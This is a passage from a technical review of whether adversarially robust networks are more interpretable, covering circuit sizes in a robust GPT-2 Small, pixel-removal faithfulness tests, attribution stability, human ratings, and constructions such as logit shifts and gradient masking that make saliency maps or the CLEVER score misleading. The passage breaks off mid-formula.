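These findings are compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 classes and may have been short of capacity. The findings do rule out the simple explanation that robust networks are more readable only because they have fewer features. If that were so, readability should be absent where adversarial training adds features, yet robust ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 have readable gradients in several of the comparisons described earlier. This comparison is loose because the attack sizes differ. Bereska and colleagues trained with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and if these are ℓ∞ limits on a pixel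 scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about three times the usual 8/255. The study also did not measure interpretability, so it is unknown whether the networks that gained features became easier or harder to understand.

A rise in effective features also does not show that interference is harmless, because the formula for F includes the features' shares but not the angles between them. A network could represent more features and still be harder to attack if their arrangement reduced interference, as the opposite pairs in the small networks seem to do. The result contradicts the prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features, but it does not establish whether attacks exploit the remaining interference.

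In tasks with three classes, moderate adversarial training often increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it, and the researchers have no explanation for this. The feature count also depends on how well the autoencoder works and on the size of its dictionary, so they recommend using the count only to compare networks measured in the same way.

### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

To understand a behaviour, one needs to know which parts of the network produce it, as well as how many features the network represents. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that is sufficient for a behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether robust training makes circuits smaller as well as reducing the number of features.

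He started from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and continued training it on a billion words and word fragments of web text. One copy was trained normally. Six others were also trained on inputs altered by a ten-step PGD attack, with different attack sizes and different weights on the adversarial loss. The attack altered the vectors that represent each word fragment inside the model, because text itself can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. In the main comparison, an attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

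The main task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". All seven models answered correctly at least 99.4% of the time, so differences in ability alone do not explain the differences between their circuits.

The robust model's representation appeared simpler when analyzed with a sparse autoencoder. On this task, the robust model had 1,196 active features at the relevant positions in the sentence, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 343 in the standard model. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower for the robust model, and it was lower for the robust model with each of three autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The rate at which the variances of the activations fall off from one principal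 direction to the next, which can be measured without an autoencoder, also indicated a simpler representation.

To find circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections between attention heads and other components by their estimated effect on the answer. He kept the top k connections as they were and gave all the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The score is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and a circuit's *faithfulness* is

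(circuit's score − score with names swapped) / (full model's score − score with names swapped)

If the full model scores 4, the swapped version −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The table shows the smallest tested number of connections at which each model reached a given level.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
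| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit is larger at 70%, equal at 80% and 85%, and much smaller above that. Elimadi does not regard the sets below 85% as real circuits, because they reproduce the behaviour too poorly. But even at 85%, the robust model's circuit is no smaller, although the model has 26% fewer active features, so one cannot infer a circuit's size from the number of active features.

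The large gaps in circuit size at high faithfulness partly reflect where the thresholds fall. With 1,000 connections, faithfulness was 87% for the standard model and 91% for the robust one, a modest difference, but only the robust model passed 90%. The standard model then improved slowly, reaching 89% with 2,000 connections and 91% with 8,000, so a slightly higher threshold requires a much larger circuit. The robust model's faithfulness was also irregular, reaching 97% with 2,000 connections, falling to 92% with 4,000 and rising to 98% with 8,000. Requiring faithfulness to stay above 95% reduces the gap from eightfold to twofold, because the robust model then needs 8,000 connections and the standard one 16,000.

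The direction of the difference seems fairly reliable within this set-up. Four of the six robust models passed a check for gradient masking, and all four needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90% and 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections to the standard model's 4,000 at 90%, and 2,000 to 8,000 at 95%. But Elimadi compared the four robust models with the same standard model and did not repeat its training with another random seed. He also measured each circuit only once, on 200 sentences. The ranking of connections relies on an approximation, so a better search might find smaller circuits in either model.

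Results from one small model show that fewer features and smaller circuits do not always go together, but not how often one occurs without the other, or whether robust training would simplify circuits in larger models. On the second task, which is to predict a year later than one given in the sentence, the robust model used 36% fewer features. Its score also fell from 0.67 to 0.44, however, so it may have used fewer features because it was worse at the task. The attack is also artificial, since a user can choose words but cannot slightly alter the vectors that represent them.

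## Tests of whether robust models give better explanations

A robust network can have a sparser gradient and a simpler internal representation without the explanations of its predictions being any better. An explanation might be better by being more faithful to the network, more stable under tiny changes to the input, or more helpful to people in a task such as predicting the network's next answer. Each of these qualities needs its own test, and robust training does not improve them all equally.

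### Tests that remove pixels

Most tests of faithfulness remove the pixels that a map ranks highest. In the *deletion* test, researchers set these pixels to zero a few at a time and record how the probability of the predicted class falls. The *insertion* test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. But Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the probability may also fall because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

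*Remove and retrain* (ROAR) avoids this problem by blanking the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image and training a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels carried information about the class. *Keep and retrain* (KAR) blanks the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should fall only a little if the map is good. *Remove and debias* (ROAD) takes less compute because it doesn't train a new network. It fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours, adds a little noise and gives the image to the original network.

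Retraining has its own weakness. It measures which pixels are informative for a new network, not which ones the original network used. Suppose that a dog's ears and the grass around it both reveal the class, and the original network uses only the ears. A faithful map highlights the ears, but a new network trained on images with the ears removed can use the grass, so its accuracy barely falls and the map scores poorly. The blank region may also reveal the class if it has the outline of a dog.

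Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used ROAR and KAR to test whether adversarial training improves gradients beyond their appearance. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of many sizes, and ranked each image's pixels by the gradient of the loss. They then blanked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks for each fraction. A gradient's score was its advantage over a random ranking. Scores generally rose with the size of the attacks used in training, with the one exception of the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR.

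The better scores came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, again with that one exception. Gradients from networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were better at picking out the most important pixels, while those from networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones. This is consistent with the sparse gradients that ℓ∞ training produces.

Kim and colleagues suggest that standard training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. A Gaussian example from Ilyas and colleagues shows the same effect. As evidence for their suggestion, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to an estimated data manifold than those for standard networks.

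ROAR looks only at the top of the ranking. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the top with the bottom:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on only the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on only the bottom k%

If these accuracies are 70% and 55%, DiffROAR is 15 points. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative than those with the largest.

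Standard fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST they did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. Standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs had negative scores whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four data sets, and training against larger attacks raised the scores further. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard ones.

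The standard ResNets' gradients may have been faithful despite the negative scores. If those networks relied on faint patterns spread over many pixels, blanking most of the image would destroy the patterns. The highest-ranked pixels could then have mattered to the original network but been nearly useless to a new one.

### Data with a known answer

To avoid this ambiguity, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew where the class information was. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square pattern changed almost no predictions, so the networks evidently relied on the digit.

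The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the ℓ2-robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the researchers always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. The researchers concluded that a standard network's gradient shows where informative features appear in other images as well as in the current one, and called this *feature leakage*.

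A smaller example shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and all the others are 0. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 in all five coordinates, whichever one contains the signal. Standard networks with one hidden layer behaved in the same way when Shah and colleagues trained them on these data. The researchers also proved a version for infinitely wide networks and slightly noisy data. Among the classifiers with the largest possible margin, there is one whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero elsewhere. The theorem does not show that training finds this particular classifier.

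Whether such a gradient is unfaithful depends on how we interpret it. If x₂ contains the signal, the gradient correctly indicates that raising x₄ would raise the score. But x₄ is 0 and contributed nothing to the current score. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give all the credit to x₂. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), tests of faithfulness can disagree because they treat an explanation as different claims about the model, use different comparisons to check those claims, and combine the results differently.

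In this example one can also see why robustness would remove the leakage. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.35 can change the sum of the five coordinates by 1.75, which is more than the signal. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore small values. One way is to use

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.4) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.4)]

where the sum runs over the first five coordinates. An attack of this size cannot push an empty coordinate past 0.4, and it leaves the signal with a contribution of at least 0.25. The gradient is now 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. When Shah and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks of this size, the gradients did single out the signal. Whether the same mechanism operates in deep networks trained on photographs is unknown.

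### Beyond the plain gradient

People who use saliency maps often choose a more elaborate method than the plain gradient. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared nine attribution methods on twelve convolutional networks for ImageNet. Three of the methods were gradient-based, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Two more, CAM and Grad-CAM, combine the channels of the network's last convolutional layer into a coarse map. The other four, including LIME and RISE, hide or blur parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

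Two of the tests measured how well the maps located the main object. One checked whether the highest-ranked pixel lay inside a box that a person had drawn around the object, and the other compared that box with one derived from the map. In these tests, robust training significantly improved all three gradient-based methods but made no significant difference to the other six. A robust network would therefore do little to help Grad-CAM locate objects. Averaged over ten standard and robust networks, Grad-CAM located the object correctly in 62.3% of images and the plain gradient in 47.0%.

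Whether a map locates the object is only indirect evidence of its faithfulness, because the network may base its prediction on something else. A faithful map of the classifier that associated horses with blue sky would highlight the sky and fail both tests.

Nourelahi and colleagues also ran the deletion and insertion tests. The robust networks did better under deletion for every group of methods, but the standard networks did better under insertion, probably because the networks differ in confidence. The standard ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. If the probability falls in a straight line to zero as pixels disappear, the area under the curve is half the starting value, or about 0.45 for the standard network and 0.28 for the robust one. A smaller area is better under deletion, so the robust network scores better even if the two maps are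 identical. Insertion favors the standard network because a larger area is better. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score. These two tests are therefore a poor way to compare robust with standard networks.

Bhusal and colleagues applied ROAD to images that all their networks classified correctly and found a modest and uneven advantage for robust networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23 for plain gradients and from 0.42 to 0.49 for integrated gradients. On ImageNette, it raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.33 to 0.40 but left the score for plain gradients at 0.13. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered both scores by 0.01.

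Traffic signs are a clearer exception. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, trained a VGG-16 network on American signs against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.01. Its maps looked noisier than those of the standard network, and their Gini index was 0.03 to 0.05 lower. On German signs, the index rose slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers blame the images' low resolution, but resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training made maps much sparser on the equally small images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. A larger training attack of 0.1 made the maps for American signs look sparser but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

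Suwal and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. On the American signs, with all but one pruning method, removing 10% to 20% of the weights made plain gradients more faithful under ROAD than either standard or adversarial training did. Other changes to a network can therefore improve its maps, sometimes more than adversarial training does.

### Stability and how to measure it

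Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways. For *input-side stability*, they added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted class, then compared the saliency maps for the original and noisy images using SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three data sets.

For *output-side stability*, they compared the change in the map with the change in the network's output. Let φ(x) be the attribution and z(x) the logits. The *relative output stability* is

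ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

where x′ ranges over small perturbations of x with the same predicted class. The division by φ(x) is separate for each pixel, and a small constant replaces the denominator if the logits hardly change. Despite the measure's name, lower values are better. Adversarial training made ROS worse in every comparison:

| Data set | Attribution | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
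|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Because adversarial training also made the maps sparser, Bhusal and colleagues interpret the result as a trade-off between sparsity and stability.

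Part of the trade-off may come from the formula for ROS, which divides the relative change in a map by the change in the logits. Suppose a perturbation causes a relative change of 0.2 in the maps of two networks, but moves the logits by 1 in the standard network and by 0.5 in the robust one. ROS is then 0.2 for the standard network and 0.4 for the robust one, although their maps are equally stable. A robust network's logits should move less, since adversarial training is largely meant to achieve this. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because they contain many tiny entries. An entry that grows from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes as much to ROS as one that grows from 1 to 2, though the smaller change would be invisible in a picture.

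The theory that Bhusal and colleagues offer concerns the change in the map itself. For their one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), the bound on changes in the plain gradient depends on the curvature of H. For integrated gradients with baseline u, they derive a bound with an additional term for the slope:

change ≤ (max|H′| · ‖w‖ + ½ · max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖) · ‖x′ − x‖

The bounds include the slope because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by x − u, so the attribution changes with x even if the gradient stays the same. They include the distance to the baseline because it magnifies any change in the average gradient. Adversarial training lowers slope and curvature, so attribution maps should be steadier, as the SSIM results show. The bounds do not predict ROS, which also depends on how far the logits move.

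Bhusal and colleagues tried to improve both kinds of stability by adding a smoothing block after the first residual or convolutional block. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the network's feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original map. They then trained the network adversarially as usual. The smoothing block kept most of the gain in sparsity and further improved SSIM. It also lowered ROS compared with adversarial training alone, but not to the level of the standard network.

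On CIFAR-10, ROS for plain gradients improved only from 2.55 to 2.54, which is too small a change to mean much. The figure for integrated gradients with smoothing is 4.36 in one of the paper's tables and 4.16 in another, a discrepancy almost as large as the effect of adversarial training. Other filters gave inconsistent results. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the ROS of plain gradients to 10.01, below the standard network's value, but raised that of integrated gradients to 11.94, well above it. Robust accuracy changed little, falling by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and rising by 1.3 on ImageNette. However, accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images fell from 70.8% to 66.6%.

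By a different measure, adversarial training makes attribution maps more stable, the opposite of the result with ROS. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* scales each map to length 1 and searches for a small perturbation that moves it as far as possible, with a penalty for changing the network's output. A sensitivity of 0 means the map keeps its direction, and the maximum is about 2. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, the average sensitivity was 0.61 after standard training and 0.21 after adversarial training. If we ignore the penalty, these values correspond to rotating the map by about 36 and 12 degrees. Unlike ROS, this measure does not divide by the change in output or by each pixel's attribution, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

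The paper mainly proposes stabilising maps by raising the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Large steps make it hard for training to settle where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so it tends to end in a flatter region. The paper proves that this should also limit the curvature with respect to the input. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a certain ratio of the layers' activations to their weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. In the experiment, a large learning rate lowered the ResNet-50's sensitivity to 0.10, half the value for adversarial training, and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty on the gradient gave a sensitivity of 0.11 and an accuracy of 84%, but took about four times as long as standard training.

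A larger learning rate also makes the maps stable without using adversarial examples, so this benefit is not unique to adversarial training. Stability is also not useful by itself. Replacing the ResNet-50's activation functions with smoother ones after training reduced the sensitivity to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

Raising the learning rate also does not reliably stabilise attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of the image. The weights come from the softmax function, which makes them add up to 1. An attacker can change them more if the network can concentrate its attention on a few parts, which a larger learning rate makes possible. Larger learning rates did make attention maps more stable in networks without softmax normalisation and with a suitable activation function.

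### Ratings and performance

People rate the explanations of robust networks higher. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the plain-gradient maps of three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without naming the networks. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their average ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's.

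The students' higher trust in the adversarially trained network is not necessarily an improvement, because that network was about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

Expert ratings support the same conclusion. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, asked six radiologists to rate from 0 to 5 how well saliency maps guided them to the correct finding. Each radiologist rated maps for 100 images of each type. One of the two robust networks used separate normalisation layers for ordinary and adversarial images, which helped it match the standard network's accuracy.

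| Images | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Training on random noise did not have the same effect. In a smaller comparison on chest X-rays, one radiologist's ratings averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for networks trained with two levels of noise and 2.14 for an adversarially trained one. Even the best average in the table falls between a "doubtful" and a "definite partial" correlation with the disease on the rating scale. The ratings also measure how well the maps agree with the disease, not with the network's reasoning. Han and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the maps make diagnosis more accurate.

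Ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. In *Why do These Match?* (2019), participants guessed which of two pictures a model would match with a third. For pictures of clothing, saliency maps made their guesses less accurate, yet every participant thought the maps had helped. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two tasks that test understanding directly. In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict how the model will respond when the input is changed. With text and tabular data, explanations that combined several methods received some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve performance on these tasks.

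In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps predicted a network's answers better, though they were right only 60.7% of the time. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and related tasks, and found that the maps sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm.

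The experiments on simulation and guessing did not compare robust with standard networks, and Nourelahi and colleagues left human tasks out of their comparison because of the cost. A fair comparison would also need a control group that sees no maps. People might predict a robust network more easily just because its mistakes are closer to their own, and without the control group, researchers would mistake this for an effect of the maps.

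### The senses of "interpretable" that improve

Adversarial training improves the plain gradient more consistently than it improves other explanation methods. The gradient usually locates objects better and ranks informative pixels higher, and after ℓ∞ training it is usually sparser, except on traffic signs. There is good evidence that plain gradients become more faithful, and weaker evidence for integrated gradients. Localisation tests showed no reliable benefit for Grad-CAM or for methods that hide parts of the image. Maps become more stable under noise and under attacks that try to change their direction, but not when their change is measured relative to the change in the logits. People like the maps better and trust them more, but these ratings do not show that people understand the network better.

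## Counterexamples to reading robustness from a smooth attribution

Adversarial training usually makes the plain gradient smaller, less curved and easier to read, but a network with such a gradient is not necessarily robust. One can change how a gradient looks without moving the decision boundary, and a gradient can have these properties even when the boundary is very close to the input. Most of the examples in this section are artificial, so they show that such cases are possible but not how common they are. Catastrophic overfitting is the exception, since it arises during ordinary one-step adversarial training.

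### Multiplying the logits

A classifier chooses the class with the highest logit. Multiplying every logit by 0.01 keeps the logits in the same order, so the classifier gives the same answers as before on both attacked and unaltered images. But it also makes each logit's gradient and curvature a hundred times smaller. A small enough factor can make both as small as desired in any network, however fragile.

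In the linear example with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the score was 10, the gradient had length 5, and the distance to the boundary was 10/5 = 2. Multiplying the score by 0.01 reduces it to 0.1 and the gradient's length to 0.05, so the distance is 0.1/0.05, which is still 2. The scaling doesn't change the ratio of the score to the gradient's length or, with several classes, the corresponding ratio for each rival class.

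Curvature needs the same correction. In the bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the curvature ν appears only in the ratios ‖g‖/ν and νc/‖g‖², where g is the gradient and c is the rise needed to change the label. Both ratios stay the same if g, ν and c all shrink by the same factor.

The same scaling can increase the gradient of the loss. Suppose that the score of 10 is the gap between two logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then has length 5/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.0002. Multiplying the score by 0.01 changes this length to 0.05/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.024. The loss gradient is then about a hundred times larger, even though the logit gradient is a hundred times smaller.

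Shrinking the loss gradient instead requires multiplying the logits by a large number. With a factor of 20, the gap is 200, and e^(−200) is too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers that most networks use. The computer then rounds the loss gradient to exactly zero, and an attack that follows it does not move, even though the boundary is still 2 away.

Training may unintentionally push a network in this direction. Pan (2026) notes in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* that a change to the last layer can widen the gap between the correct logit and the others without changing any prediction. The loss becomes so flat that attacks with few steps stall, while longer attacks still reach the decision boundary.

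### Adding the same function to every logit

Rescaling cannot turn a noisy saliency map into a clean one, because drawing the map discards the scale anyway. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a change that can. Take any function g of the input and add it to the logit of every class. The probability of class i becomes

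exp(fᵢ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + g(x)) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. Every probability stays the same at every input, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), which can be anything.

If g is minus the logit of class 1, adding g to every logit makes the class 1 logit zero everywhere, so its gradient and curvature vanish and its saliency map is blank. If g(x) = ½K‖x‖² instead, each gradient gains the term Kx, a scaled copy of the image. Suppose that the original gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to an image of length 20. With K = 1, the cosine between the new gradient and the image is 0.999, so the saliency map looks like the image, however fragile the network is. The alignment measure of Etmann and colleagues would also be close to its maximum if computed from a single logit.

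In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried such a shift on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their g was ten times the sum of the activations in the top left position of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. The network's outputs did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the loss does not depend on it.

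The natural reply is to use a gradient that does not depend on g. The gradient of a probability is

∇p_c = p_c · (∇f_c − Σᵢ pᵢ∇fᵢ)

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient adds ∇g to both terms in the brackets, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the additions cancel. They also cancel in the gradient of the loss and in the difference between two logit gradients, which the distance formula uses. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, so a logit shift cannot explain the contrast they saw between standard and robust networks.

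Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probability gradients, but point out that these tend to vanish when the network is very confident, so Grad-CAM may work better with logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still disputed, and proves that a Grad-CAM map computed from a probability is, before the final ReLU, a weighted sum of differences between the class maps computed from logits.

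Logit gradients usually have some structure, even though ordinary training leaves g free and so allows them to be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that this is because the logits also serve as a rough model of which images are probable, as in the energy-based view of classifiers. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that pulls the logit gradient towards the direction in which images become more probable, or one that has the opposite effect. They then generated images by following the logit gradients and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

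| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| towards probable images | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| opposite penalty | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network trained with the opposite penalty was more accurate than the one trained towards probable images, yet its gradients were the noisiest of the four. The readability of a logit gradient therefore depends partly on something other than the network's accuracy. The recognition scores should be interpreted with the same caution as the Inception Score. Srinivas and Fleuret also did not hold the predictions fixed, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the logit shift.

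### The network that SmoothGrad describes

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Differentiating and averaging can be done in either order:

average of ∇f(x + noise) = ∇(average of f(x + noise))

The right-hand side is the plain gradient of the noise-averaged version of f. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this as a proposition about any model. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an ordinary saliency map of the averaged function rather than of f, the network actually in use.

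This other network can be much more robust. Take a one-variable classifier that chooses one class when

f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(100x)

is positive and the other when it is negative. At x = 0.08, f is positive, but it falls to zero at about x = 0.057, only 0.023 away. The slope at 0.08 is −0.46, and nearby it swings between −9 and 11. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the sine wave by about 0.000004, which leaves almost exactly the function x. The SmoothGrad value is therefore about 1 everywhere. It describes a classifier whose boundary is at zero, 0.08 away, more than three times as far as the boundary of the classifier in use.

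SmoothGrad's averaging guarantees a smooth map. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues prove that if f never exceeds F in absolute value, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs. For a probability, F is 1, so with σ = 0.5 the factor is 8. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, so it holds for fragile and robust networks alike. A SmoothGrad map that changes slowly is therefore no evidence of whether the network is robust.

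The averaged network's predictions are also stable, as in randomized smoothing. Kaur and colleagues give a bound for any function with values between 0 and 1. If the averaged probability of a class is p, an ℓ2 perturbation of length r cannot lower it below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the averaged probability stays above 0.78. The original network's probability could fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the same distance. Getting the robustness that the map suggests requires using the averaged classifier, which means running the network many times for each image.

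Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues also attacked the attribution maps of normally trained networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of flower photographs, searching for small perturbations that changed the map but kept the predicted class. By most of their measures, SmoothGrad maps resisted these attacks better than plain gradients and integrated gradients did. The SmoothGrad maps were therefore fairly stable even though normally trained networks have almost no robust accuracy at the usual attack sizes.

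### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Some attribution methods can produce a clean map even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

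In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an MNIST image. A person could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of an Inception v3 network, the outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the attributions no longer agreed with the original ones. A map that ignores signs does not show this change. Integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image shows through even if the gradient is random.

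Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They show how the two can look alike when the network has one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even with random filters.

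*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the data. When images contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights. The criticism therefore does not apply to the plain gradient, which most studies of robust networks use, but a clean map from guided backpropagation does not even show that the network was trained.

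Researchers have also changed explanations deliberately. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned networks to produce misleading attribution maps with little loss of accuracy, and Dombrowski and colleagues made tiny changes to images that altered the map but left the output almost the same. In 2020, Anders and colleagues showed that modifying a network can change its explanations without changing its predictions on the data.

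Changing the image gives a clear counterexample. If two images of the same predicted class are 0.1 apart, their distances to the decision boundary differ by at most 0.1, yet their attribution maps may look completely different. Changing the network is less conclusive, because two networks that agree on the data may still differ under attack. The logit shift avoids this problem because it preserves the output at every input.

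### Gradients at a few points and the ball around them

CLEVER, a score proposed in 2018, estimates the bound on the gradient that a guarantee of robustness would need. It measures the gradient at random points near the image and extrapolates statistically to the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. From this it estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the prediction.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network that defeats the estimate. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

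h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

This function rounds every pixel up to the next of 255 levels. Between levels, a small change to a pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero at any randomly chosen point. CLEVER would therefore score the network as extremely robust, as if it were constant. But the rounding changes each pixel by less than 1/255, so an adversarial example for the original network will usually still work.

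CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp to meet that formal requirement. If the ramps cover one billionth of each stair, the function's slope on them is a billion times that of the original network. When CLEVER samples 1,000 points around a CIFAR-10 image, it examines about three million pixel values, and the chance that any of them lies on a ramp is about 0.3%.

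The staircase on its own gives a blank map, which might arouse suspicion. A further addition can make the map look clean. Let s be the gap between two logits of the fragile network, and replace it with

s(h(x)) + 0.000001 · (r·x)

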